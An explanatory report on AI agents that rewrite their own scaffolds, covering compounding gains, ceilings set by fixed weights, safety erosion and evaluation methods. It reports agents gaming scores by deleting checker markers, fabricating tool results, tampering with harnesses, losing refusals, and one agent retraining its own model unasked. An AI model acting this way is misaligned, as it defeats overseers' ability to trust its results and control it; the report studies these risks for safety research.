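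The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Version 47 came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to conclude that it was faster, and say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive. Both final grades are also very close to the 0.778 from the original run. The tasks may have had little room left for improvement, in which case even a much better improver would have finished at about the same grade.

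The test therefore doesn't show that AIDE² became a better improver, but it doesn't rule it out either. At the least, version 47 did the improver's job about as well as an agent that took people two years to build.

### The best case for early compounding

The strongest results come from SpecRSI, the system in *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026). In a test that swapped improvers but kept the same starting agent, updating the improver raised its gain from 5.7 to 6.9 points, and the updated improver did better with all five random seeds. Over 20 rounds, the system gained 42.1 points when its improver could learn and 21.2 when it couldn't. The average gain was positive in every round after the first.

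Doubling the total is a large effect, but it doesn't mean the gains accelerated. A gain of 42.1 points over 20 rounds averages 2.1 points a round, far less than the 5.7 or 6.9 points from a search in the swap test. The gains probably shrank as the run went on, though more slowly than with a frozen improver. The reported costs also include training, so some of the improver's progress may have come from changes to its weights.

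SpecRSI's updated improver was 6.9 / 5.7 ≈ 1.2 times as productive as the old one, and MetaRSI's was 7.2 / 4.9 ≈ 1.5 times. If the problem got twice as hard every round while the improver got better by one of these factors, each gain would be about 0.6 times the previous one at SpecRSI's rate and 0.73 times at MetaRSI's. The total gain would be about 25 or 38 points, respectively, up from 20 in the halving example. Improver gains of this size would make self-improvement go further, but it would still level off.

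Even this calculation assumes that the improver keeps getting better at the same rate, which a single swap test can't show. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. Chen and colleagues would likewise require repeated swap tests in which the new improver's advantage grows.

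*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, similarly concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, "in limited settings", get better at producing later ones, but that studies don't yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". SpecRSI and Hyperagents fit that description, since both have better improvers but neither shows gains that speed up.

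The verdict applies to small experiments, but AI companies can run much larger ones. *From Grind to Grasp* also points out that even if each further improvement takes more work, progress can speed up in calendar time when more contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. A company with thousands of agents could therefore improve its scaffolds faster every month even if no single agent's gains compound.

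### Who sets the goal

In most of these systems, people still choose the tasks and decide how to score them. Hyperagents can rewrite its meta agent but not the scoring, and in the main experiments it can't change how it picks which versions to build on. MetaRSI isolates its evaluator from everything the system can edit.

Phil Schmid, in an essay on agents that edit their own scaffolds, argues that recursion is incomplete unless the system also improves how it judges its changes, so that later changes must pass harder tests that the system still can't cheat. He thinks Hyperagents comes close to this standard but remains bounded.

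Xie (2026) makes a related argument in *Dalek*. An agent may write a new tool, but files, loading programs and human operators outside the agent determine whether the tool survives a restart or passes to a copy. Xie considers the improvement the machine's own only if the machine can also revise the rules for building its successor and pass on the revised rules.

The scoring is best kept out of the agent's reach, because an agent that learns from its own judgments can appear to improve steadily and indefinitely without getting any better. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, a model learned from its own judgments of its answers. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that exactly matched the correct answer stayed at 20 percent.

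*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tries a compromise in which the graders evolve along with the agents but have to agree with a fixed set of human judgments. This doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues report that the system's evolved proof-writing agent appeared to beat a human-designed one, but only matched it (4.03 against 4.08) once the system's own grader was removed from the panel.

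Human control of the goal limits how far a loop can go. A fixed test can't guide an agent that already gets full marks, and it doesn't reward improvement at anything it doesn't measure. But an improver can still get better under a score it can't change, as the meta agents in Hyperagents did. Who chose the goal also matters little to a threshold for faster AI research. People told AIDE² to produce better AI researchers, and if its improver ever becomes better at that, the research will still speed up.

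## How far can a new scaffold take a model whose weights stay fixed?

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the visual games of ARC-AGI-3 in a scaffold adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent in the standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's model. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

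The two scaffolds differ mainly in what they let the model remember. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explained in September, the standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work. The table gives some of the results for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, at different settings for how much it reasons before acting.

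| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Even with reasoning set to "none", the model scored 34 points higher in the adapted scaffold than its best result in the standard one. The adapted scaffold also cost less at every reasoning setting, so higher spending doesn't explain the gain.

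OpenAI staff, not the model, made this change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent in the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* described rebuilding the scaffold to keep the reasoning and to summarize old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the new scaffold restored the conditions the model was trained under. An agent might have found the same fix, since both settings are ordinary code, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would have.

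GPT-6 Astra did build its own tools in a third scaffold, called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, then programs for combat and predicting patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Researchers noticed before 2026 how much a finished model can gain from what people build around it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed five kinds of published techniques: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than 5 times as much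 compute, and some to more than 20 times. A developer that tripled its training compute every year would need about a year and a half to reach a fivefold increase. However, some of the techniques involved further training, so not all of the improvement came from scaffolding. The estimates were also based on other people's benchmark results, not new experiments.

### The argument for a ceiling

Even if a new scaffold greatly improves a model with fixed weights, the gains may have a limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue mathematically for such a limit, starting with an agent that revises its work in rounds.

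Take a measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1, such as the share of tests a program passes. Call its starting value V₀, and suppose that round t raises it by ηₜ (eta). The gains can't add up to more than the room left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.6 out of 1 has 0.4 left to gain, so at most eight rounds can add 0.05 or more. Gains must eventually shrink toward zero for any agent or person whose work has a maximum score.

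An agent usually runs out of room before it reaches the maximum, because it can't make every possible change. The agent stuck on a flaky test, for example, couldn't confirm its repairs until it had a script to isolate the test. If B is the best quality it can reach with the tools it has, the limit becomes

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

With B at 0.7, the agent that starts at 0.6 can make only two gains of 0.05. B stays fixed as long as the set of changes the agent can make stays the same, so the agent levels off at or below B.

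A scaffold rewrite may enlarge that set. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues define V\*(W) as a ceiling that a model with weights W cannot exceed with any scaffold it can construct. The total gain from a starting value V₀ is then at most V\*(W) − V₀, and only a change to the weights or the model's architecture can raise the ceiling.

Suppose V\*(W), the limit set by the fixed weights, is 0.9. The agent improves quickly at first, then slows near 0.7. It writes a new tool that raises its current scaffold's limit to 0.8, and it improves quickly again until it nears 0.8. A developer who tested the agent during the first slowdown would think it had finished improving. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore conclude that frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling but not steady behavior on the way to it. A developer could also make the opposite mistake, because an agent can keep extending its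 reach while each new tool adds less than the one before.

The argument depends on two assumptions:

- A scaffold rewrite can enlarge the set of changes within the agent's reach while the weights stay the same.
- The weights set a ceiling, V\*(W), that holds for every scaffold the model can construct.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state both assumptions but didn't measure either. They checked the algebra with the proof checker Lean, but it can't check whether real agents fit the assumptions.

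The first assumption is plausible. In one of Wang and colleagues' long games, GPT-5.6 Terra cleared many more levels once it could write tools as well as notes. The tools seem to have extended what the model could do, though a different run with notes alone might have got further.

The second assumption is less secure than it seems. Unlike a test score, which has a maximum by definition, AI research has no obvious maximum, because a developer can always try to train a better model. If quality has no maximum, the arithmetic in the first step no longer applies, and the second assumption is the only reason left to expect a ceiling.

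V\*(W) also depends on the computing budget. A language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts and a reliable test it could eventually find nearly any program. The ceiling is therefore informative only when stated with a limit on computing, and it may rise if the developer raises that limit.

Finally, the definition includes only scaffolds that the model itself can build. OpenAI's engineers built the one that brought GPT-6 Astra to 99.9 percent. If people or a stronger model can write better scaffolds than the agent can, they may get more than V\*(W) from the same weights.

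### Adding more agents

A developer could also run many agents at once without changing their scaffolds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that choosing the best of several agents' answers has exactly the same ceiling as using the best agent alone, though it may reach that ceiling sooner.

This is true for a single task, but a company's agents work on many. If one agent can solve the first 30 of 60 tasks and another can solve the last 30, a system that tests both agents' answers and keeps the better one solves all 60. The gain depends on the agents failing at different tasks and on tests that recognize a good answer. Without tests, the system might have to take a vote, which fails on any task that most of the agents get wrong.

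Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents, made from two Claude models and three ways of giving feedback, on 55 software repairs. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, or 42 percent. In every round there was at least one task that all 30 failed. Agents built on models from different companies might have more varied weaknesses, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Gains that shrink for more than one reason

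The main evidence that gains shrink with each revision comes from the same 55 repairs, which are drawn from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. An agent had four rounds at each repair, and the researchers ran the project's own tests after every round. With Claude Sonnet, successive revisions raised the average best score so far by 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, they raised it by 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033.

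Part of this decline arises because the agent stopped once it had solved a task, and every solved task added a zero to the average. With Sonnet, 113 of 275 attempts still had room to improve at the first revision, and only 49 did at the last. Averaging the gain over only those attempts gives roughly 0.38 at the first revision and 0.16 at the last, so the gains still shrink by more than half. The tasks left at the end were the hardest, which could account for the rest of the decline.

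The scaffold also stayed the same throughout. The agent revised its repairs to other people's software, not its own tools, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting the scaffold would have restarted the gains.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also studied 401 sessions at a software company in which programmers and AI tools wrote code together. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of lines added or deleted per commit fell as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 0.77 times as many lines as the one before, so the fifth would change about a third as many as the first.

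Changes also shrank, by a factor of 0.86 per commit, in 9,395 sessions by programmers who worked before AI tools existed. People tend to write most of a program first and polish it afterward, and AI-assisted work may follow the same pattern for the same reason. The shrinking changes could therefore mean that the agent has a fixed reach and is running out of useful changes, or they could reflect ordinary editing. These records can't separate the two explanations.

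At the end of a session, the net lines of code that remained were about 55 percent of all lines added and deleted, both for Claude Opus and for the less capable Sonnet. This goes against another prediction, that more of a stronger model's code might survive because the model can reach more. It isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the programmers chose the model and often used Opus for planning, and because surviving code isn't necessarily good code. The experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed but did not run could determine the cause.

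### Changing the scaffold, then the weights

If the weights limit how much scaffold changes can improve an agent, an agent that has stopped gaining from those changes should start gaining again when someone retrains its model. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs of an agent that runs on a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, and rewrites the agent's scaffold. When progress stalls, Claude switches to training the smaller model by reinforcement learning. The last column below is calculated from the paper's scores.

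| Task | Start | Best after scaffold changes | Best after weight changes as well | Scaffold's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics processor (1,500 divided by runtime in microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% |
| Cleaning up noisy gene-activity data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% |

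Training the model helped every time, and on the graphics program it accounted for almost all of the improvement, cutting the runtime from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training gives a model knowledge of its field that no prompt or scaffold can supply.

The graphics program is their best example. Most of the programs the model wrote failed to compile or ran slowly, and rewarding the rare good ones taught it how to use that particular processor. But a scaffold can also contain a manual for the processor or examples of fast programs, and the experiment doesn't show how well gpt-oss-120b would have done with either.

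On the gene data, the scaffold search seems to have stopped too early. After the first round of training, the model added two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones, since a cell can't contain a fractional or negative number of molecules. That step raised the score from 0.241 to 0.289. Any scaffold editor could have written those two lines, so the best scaffold the search had found, which scored 0.241, was not the best possible.

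On the legal cases, the improver built the scaffold around a small conventional text classifier, which learns from labeled cases which sequences of characters go with which charge. Much of the 36.5-point gain from changing the scaffold therefore came from a second learned model, separate from the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Some of the later 20-point gain may not carry over to new cases, because the researchers rewarded the model during training for its results on the same test cases they used for the final score.

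Hebbar and colleagues didn't try training the model without changing the scaffold first. Their results show that retraining can restart progress after a scaffold search has stalled. The search may have stalled because it reached a ceiling on what a new scaffold can do with fixed weights, or because it was not a very good search.

### The same weights with different improvers

In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) kept the weights fixed and had an improver rewrite a skill, a set of reusable written instructions that another model follows. Developers usually prescribe how the rewriting works. SkillOpt, for instance, collects results in fixed batches, allows only small edits, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score. Xue and Yang compared this with letting the improver design its own process by deciding which evidence to look at, what to rewrite and when to stop. The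 improver could not control the goal, the budget or the scoring.

With GPT-5.5 as the improver, the self-designed process won 12 of 14 comparisons with two prescribed methods, SkillOpt and GEPA, tied one, and lost one by 0.21 points. Against SkillOpt, it typically used about a third of the tokens budgeted for trying out the instructions. GPT-5.5's prior knowledge alone was not enough to match this performance. When it had to rewrite the skill once, without seeing any results, the new version did worse than the self-designed process in all four tests.

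Weaker improvers did worse on their own. The table shows how one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored on two sets of unseen questions with instructions written by different improvers. Before any improver rewrote its instructions, the model scored 30.6 percent on LiveMath and 66.9 percent on SearchQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Improver | LiveMath, self-designed process | LiveMath, SkillOpt | SearchQA, self-designed process | SearchQA, SkillOpt |
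|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | no valid action | 55.6% | no valid action | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The middle model's own process improved on the starting instructions, but SkillOpt did better by 9.7 points on LiveMath and 3.5 on SearchQA. The smallest model couldn't operate the self-designed process at all. SearchQA is the more reliable test because it has 1,400 questions to LiveMath's 124. Ding and colleagues also found LiveMath answers that could be identified by their wording, so some of the large gains there may not reflect better mathematics. Each score comes from a single run.

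Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues read this result as support for their theory, since it suggests that an agent can improve its scaffold only as far as its model allows. This reading is fair for an agent that works on itself. But Xue and Yang never changed the weights of the small model that answered the questions, and its SearchQA score under the self-designed process still rose from 68.1 to 75.1 percent when GPT-5.5 replaced the middle model as the improver.

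An old model can become more capable after its training ends, even if its weights stay the same. When a developer finishes a stronger model, it can use that model to rewrite the scaffolds of the cheaper agents it already runs. Those agents may then do things that no earlier test revealed.

### Where the ceiling lies

An agent with frozen weights will level off eventually, however often it rewrites its scaffold. This makes the agent safe only if V\*(W) is below the level of ability that would be dangerous. Nobody has measured V\*(W) for any model, or shown where it lies in relation to a safety threshold.

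The ceiling is hard to measure because tests can only show that it is at least as high as the best result so far. When a search stops finding improvements, it may have reached the ceiling, or it may have missed a better scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 was a poor guide to what its weights could do, and so was the 0.241 on the gene data. Benchmarks also saturate. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent with the adapted scaffold, so a better scaffold could add almost nothing to that score, even if it improved the model's other abilities.

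The weights may also constrain an agent less as it gets better at programming. The legal scaffold in SIA contained a small classifier with learned weights of its own. An agent that could write good training code might train a much stronger model for its scaffold to call. Its original weights would still be frozen, but V\*(W) would by definition have to account for whatever the new model could do.

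How much the uncertainty matters depends on where the agent starts. Agents with well-tuned scaffolds seem to gain zero to five points on unfamiliar tasks, which is unlikely to take a model across a threshold if it starts far below. A model close to the threshold might need only a small gain, so knowing that its gains have a limit is of little use without knowing what the limit is.

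## Does an agent stay safe when it rewrites its scaffold?

In the experiments so far, agents that rewrote their scaffolds often became less safe. Some refused far fewer harmful requests afterward, and some raised their scores without doing the work. This happened even though nobody attacked the agents and their weights stayed the same.

This matters for thresholds because a developer approves a particular system with particular safeguards. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and some are outside the agent, such as the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) it runs in. But many are part of the scaffold, including the standing instructions, the list of permitted actions and the step that asks a person to confirm a payment. An agent that can edit its scaffold may be able to edit these too. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with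 the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), which presents one such agent, lists two risks of the approach, cheating on the evaluation and removing safety restrictions.

Measuring an agent against a capability threshold can fail to reveal that it has lost a safeguard. An agent that stops asking for confirmation but gets no better at AI research is no closer to the threshold, even though the developer's approval depended on the confirmation step.

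### Raising the score without doing the work

*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports this kind of cheating in a side experiment. The model sometimes claimed to have run a tool when it hadn't, and made up the results. The researchers set the system to fix this fault and scored each new version out of 2. Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by making the fault less common. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing anything, by removing the markers that the checking code looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

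The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent. Gaming was more frequent when they left the code visible, so hiding it seems to help, but it didn't prevent this case. The agent may not have meant to cheat, since the comments in its edit describe a change of format. Either way, a developer who looked only at the scores would have picked this version as the best.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published records of several systems for similar edits. They define tampering broadly, to include edits that make a version look better than it is, exceed the agent's permissions, or leave records incomplete. Their AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged at least one edit in 63.1 percent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6 percent of Hyperagents' rounds. The rate was 18.3 percent for AFlow, which searches for better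 workflows.

Some of these flags are probably false alarms. In a trial with planted edits, Luna found 74.9 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, Luna would flag at least one edit in about 48 percent of rounds made up of ten harmless edits (1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). The real rate may be lower, because the harmless edits in the trial closely resembled the bad ones. Wang, Zhang and Shao checked only a sample of Luna's findings by hand.

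Their finding that some flagged edits persist is more worrying than the rates. In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, some edits that Luna flagged in the first ten rounds remained in the final best agent, after 80 to 100 rounds.

### Losing safe behavior

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution." In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it learned as memories. In another, AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for coding exercises. The researchers then gave both agents harmful coding requests. They also tried a simple fix for each, telling the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to consider safety when choosing between answers.

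| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Each experiment used only one model, and the second model was already bad at refusing harmful requests. Still, neither agent had practiced anything harmful, and neither fix restored the original behavior.

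The evolved workflow drafted three answers and chose one, which is not alarming in itself. But the selection step tended to select the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the more harmful one. Selecting this way could sharply reduce refusals. If each draft had an independent 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three drafts did, it would refuse 0.363³ ≈ 4.8 percent of requests, close to the 5.6 percent observed. Drafts by the same model aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck.

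Shao and colleagues also tested tools. Agents built on eight models first did a harmless task, during which they could make a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. On average, the second task ended unsafely 65.5 percent of the time, from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 percent for GPT-4o. Without a comparison group of agents that couldn't keep tools, it is hard to tell how much of this came from self-modification and how much from the models' usual security failures. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's code. When considering public software with hidden malicious code, the most cautious model refused to adopt it only 7.3 percent of the time. A direct instruction to check for safety raised that to 69 percent.

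Safety can also disappear suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent's safety held steady for the first 50 rounds, so a developer who tested it at round 50 would have approved it. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to connect refunds with good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by the test at round 60.

A follow-up, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), addresses the missing comparison by pairing each personal assistant that could modify its own standing instructions, memory or tools with a copy that couldn't change. The assistants handled a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and medical records. They first did ordinary tasks with feedback that encouraged them to be faster or more thorough. The researchers then stopped the self-modification and tested whether the new habits caused harm elsewhere.

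The modified assistants completed 47.2 percent of the 720 test tasks, up from 35.7 percent for the unmodified copies. But they behaved unsafely in 316 of the tests (43.9 percent), and the copies in none. This contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests in which only the modified assistant would behave unsafely. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, the modified assistants behaved unsafely in 1,105 (32 percent) and the copies in 833 (24 percent). Even this 8-point gap isn't an estimate for everyday use, because the search kept revising candidates to separate the two. The results do show that ordinary feedback can be enough to make an agent less safe.

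Changes to tools led to unsafe behavior in 55.8 percent of the tests, compared with 38.8 percent for changes to instructions and 37.1 percent for changes to memory. One assistant wrote a tool that should have removed private details by default but did so only when asked. In the instructions, a new rule for "all future" tasks often overrode an older safety rule.

### From the scaffold to the weights

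An agent may change its underlying model as well as its scaffold. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security firm Irregular in September 2026, describes a coding agent that retrained and replaced the model it ran on during a routine maintenance task, although nobody had told it to. The model was an open-weights model, meaning that its weights are free to download.

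Whether an agent can change its weights as well as its scaffold therefore depends partly on what it can access. A company that rents a model over the internet has no access to the weights, so its agents can't change them. An AI company's own research agents may need that access for their work. If the AI company applies lighter rules to scaffold changes, it has to make sure that these agents change nothing else.

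### Readable changes, and who reads them

A good argument on the other side is that changes to a scaffold are easier to audit than changes to weights. A scaffold is code and text, so a developer can save every version, compare any two line by line and restore an earlier one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records which version each agent came from and what changed. In the Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues logged every prompt, tool call and code change and published the logs for others to audit. The tampering audit depended on records like these, and nobody could audit a change to billions of weights in the same way.

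However, records help only if reviewers check them for the right problems. Researchers monitored the Darwin Gödel Machine's code changes and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior, yet Luna later flagged most of its rounds. Both findings could be correct, because an edit can falsify a record without malice, and a reviewer looking for malice could easily let it pass.

The number of changes makes this harder. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, of which five are bad. GPT-5.6 Sol, the auditor that found the most planted bad edits in the trial, caught 86.7 percent of them and wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of the harmless edits. At those rates, it would flag about four of the five bad edits and about 93 harmless ones. A person would then have to read about 97 edits instead of 1,000, but there would still be about a 51 percent chance that at least one bad edit got through (1 − 0.867⁵).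 The auditing is cheap, at about 14 cents per code change in the trial. Having people sort the real problems from the false alarms is the larger expense. Zhang and colleagues also warn that self-improving systems have the "potential to evolve faster than human oversight".

An AI could also do the sorting. In ELITE, Ren and colleagues had the agent's own model read the proposed edits and decide which to keep, and it caught at least one dangerous change to the file editor. But the same model had written those edits, so it may overlook flaws that it missed when writing them.

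Some problems aren't visible in the code. A reviewer would probably have approved AFlow's three-draft workflow, and in Shao and colleagues' tool tests, nearly half of the unsafe outcomes came from careless use of a sound tool. Monitoring what the agent thinks and does can catch some of these cases, but it can miss faults that are in the code. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an assistant's written reasoning. On one model, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped about 90 percent of the harm from changed instructions or memory but only 55 percent of the harm from changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

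The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers also worry that repeated self-modification will produce code too complicated for people to understand. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) is mildly reassuring. It tested five coding systems on 100 short sequences of maintenance tasks and found that agents did worse when they built on their own earlier changes. This was because those changes had left tests failing, not because the code had become harder to maintain. But the agents were working on other people's software, and the study measured how well agents could maintain the modified code, not whether a person could understand it.

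Small losses can also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a model that retrains itself may pass a safety check in every generation and still end up unsafe. The same could happen to a scaffold. If a developer allows the refusal rate for harmful requests to fall by 1 percentage point with each version, 30 versions could lower it from 99 to 69 percent without failing a check. Comparing every version with the one the developer first approved would reveal the decline.

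Reversing changes also has limits. Developers can restore saved weights too, so the advantage of a scaffold over weights is that they can undo one change and keep the rest. This gets harder as edits build on each other, because removing a bad edit from round 5 could break dozens of later edits that rely on it. Restoring the approved version avoids this problem but loses every improvement made since.

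Neither kind of reversal undoes what the agent did in the meantime. If an assistant has already sent someone's medical records to an employer, restoring its old scaffold won't retrieve them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a rollback covers only the effects it was designed to recover from, and recommends separate authorization and spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

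## How can evaluators measure what the scaffold contributes?

The most direct method is to keep the model fixed, change only the scaffold and compare the results. Evaluators can do this with a single agent, but most thresholds for AI research concern the pace of a whole company's research. The scaffold's contribution to that pace is much harder to measure because new models, new scaffolds, more staff and more computing power are all added at the same time.

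### One model, four scaffolds

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues designed the single-agent experiment but did not run it. It would pair one frozen model with four scaffolds, each adding an ability to the one before:

- no tools
- running tests
- searching the code
- writing new tools and keeping them for later rounds

The agent would attempt the same tasks with each scaffold over several rounds of revision and complete every round, even after solving a task. In the researchers' own experiment on 55 software repairs, the agent stopped as soon as it succeeded, which made the shrinking gains hard to interpret.

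The evaluator would record the average gain per round and pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose pass@k as a practical stand-in for the set of changes an agent can reach, which nobody can observe directly.

If they are right that a new scaffold can enlarge this set, pass@k should level off at a higher value for each scaffold that does so. Only the tool-writing agent could raise that level partway through a run. Two results would count against them. If pass@k leveled off at the same value for all four scaffolds, an auditor could check only the model and miss nothing. If the gains shrank in the same way with every scaffold, as those from programmers' changes did before AI tools, the usual course of editing would be enough to explain the data.

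### New tasks, or the same tasks sooner

If an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, it solves the task at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the original agent faces 100 tasks. It has a 60 percent chance of solving each of 50 easy ones, a 5 percent chance on each of 30 hard ones, and no chance on the other 20. A faster file editor raises its chances to 90 percent on the easy tasks and 20 percent on the hard ones, but doesn't help with the last 20. A test-isolation script doesn't change its chances on the first 80 tasks, but gives it a 20 percent chance on each of the last 20.

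| Scaffold | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5% | 62.0% | 79.8% |
| With the faster editor | 51.0% | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| With the test-isolation script | 35.5% | 79.9% | 99.8% |

On a single attempt, the editor looks much better than the script. At ten attempts, the two tools look about equally good. It takes 100 attempts to show clearly that the editor helps the agent solve the same tasks in fewer attempts, while the script lets it solve new ones. Comparing two scaffolds at the same k, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest, is therefore not enough unless k is large. Testing four scaffolds on 100 tasks, with 100 attempts at each task, would take 40,000 attempts. If each attempt costs about a dollar, the experiment would cost about $40,000, which an AI company could easily afford.

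Failing every one of k attempts doesn't prove that an agent can't solve a task, even when k is large. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt has about a 90 percent chance of failing all 100 attempts. This uncertainty has limited importance for safety, because a tool that raises the chance of success to one in five makes a practical difference whether evaluators call the result a new ability or an improvement to an existing one.

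Pass@k also depends on the tests. If each wrong solution has a 1 percent chance of passing, an agent that can't solve a task has a 63 percent chance of appearing to solve it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In the 55-repair experiment, Claude Sonnet's success rate was 85 to 89 percent when a repair had to pass 60 percent of the tests, but 71 to 75 percent when it had to pass all of them. Before running the agents, the researchers tried their scoring program on repairs they knew to be correct, and it rejected 23 of the first 50. They then fixed the shared faults and rebuilt the set of tasks.

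### The controls

The coding agent in the earlier example went from 60 to 85 percent after rewriting its scaffold for two months. To measure how much the rewriting contributed, an evaluator needs a saved copy of the scaffold from the original test. The evaluator freezes that copy and the current scaffold, then runs both with the same weights on tasks that played no part in the rewriting. If the new scaffold uses twice as many tokens per task, the evaluator doubles the old one's token budget to allow extra attempts. Any remaining difference in scores is a better estimate of what the new scaffold adds than the original 25-point gain.

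That comparison measures how well the agent performs tasks. To learn whether the agent has also become better at improving itself, the evaluator needs a swap test of the old and new improvers.

Measurement is also harder when an agent writes tools during the test, because its attempts no longer all use the same scaffold. If the agent writes a script on its third attempt and uses it on the seventh, pass@10 mixes the results of two scaffolds. The evaluator can restore the original scaffold before each attempt, or count a whole run, including all the tools it produces, as one attempt.

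Gains of five points or less, which are all a well-tuned agent is likely to make, also take a lot of tasks to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 65 percent at the usual level of significance, an evaluator who tries each task once, with separate tasks for each scaffold, needs about

7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

tasks per scaffold. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks, several times each, brings the number down, but probably not to the 60 that most scaffold experiments use. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran into this themselves. They found no effect from giving the agent different kinds of feedback, and calculated that a proper test would have needed seven to nine times their 55 tasks.

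### What evaluators record now

Neither METR nor the UK AI Security Institute seems to publish a record of what an agent changed in its own scaffold during a test. The institute's software, Inspect, has no standard entry for such changes. An evaluator could add one by copying the agent's files before and after each task and listing the differences. The evaluator could then repeat the later tasks with the original files to see whether the changes had helped. If the agent solved 70 percent of the last 20 tasks with the tools it had added and 55 percent without them, the tools would have contributed 15 percentage points.

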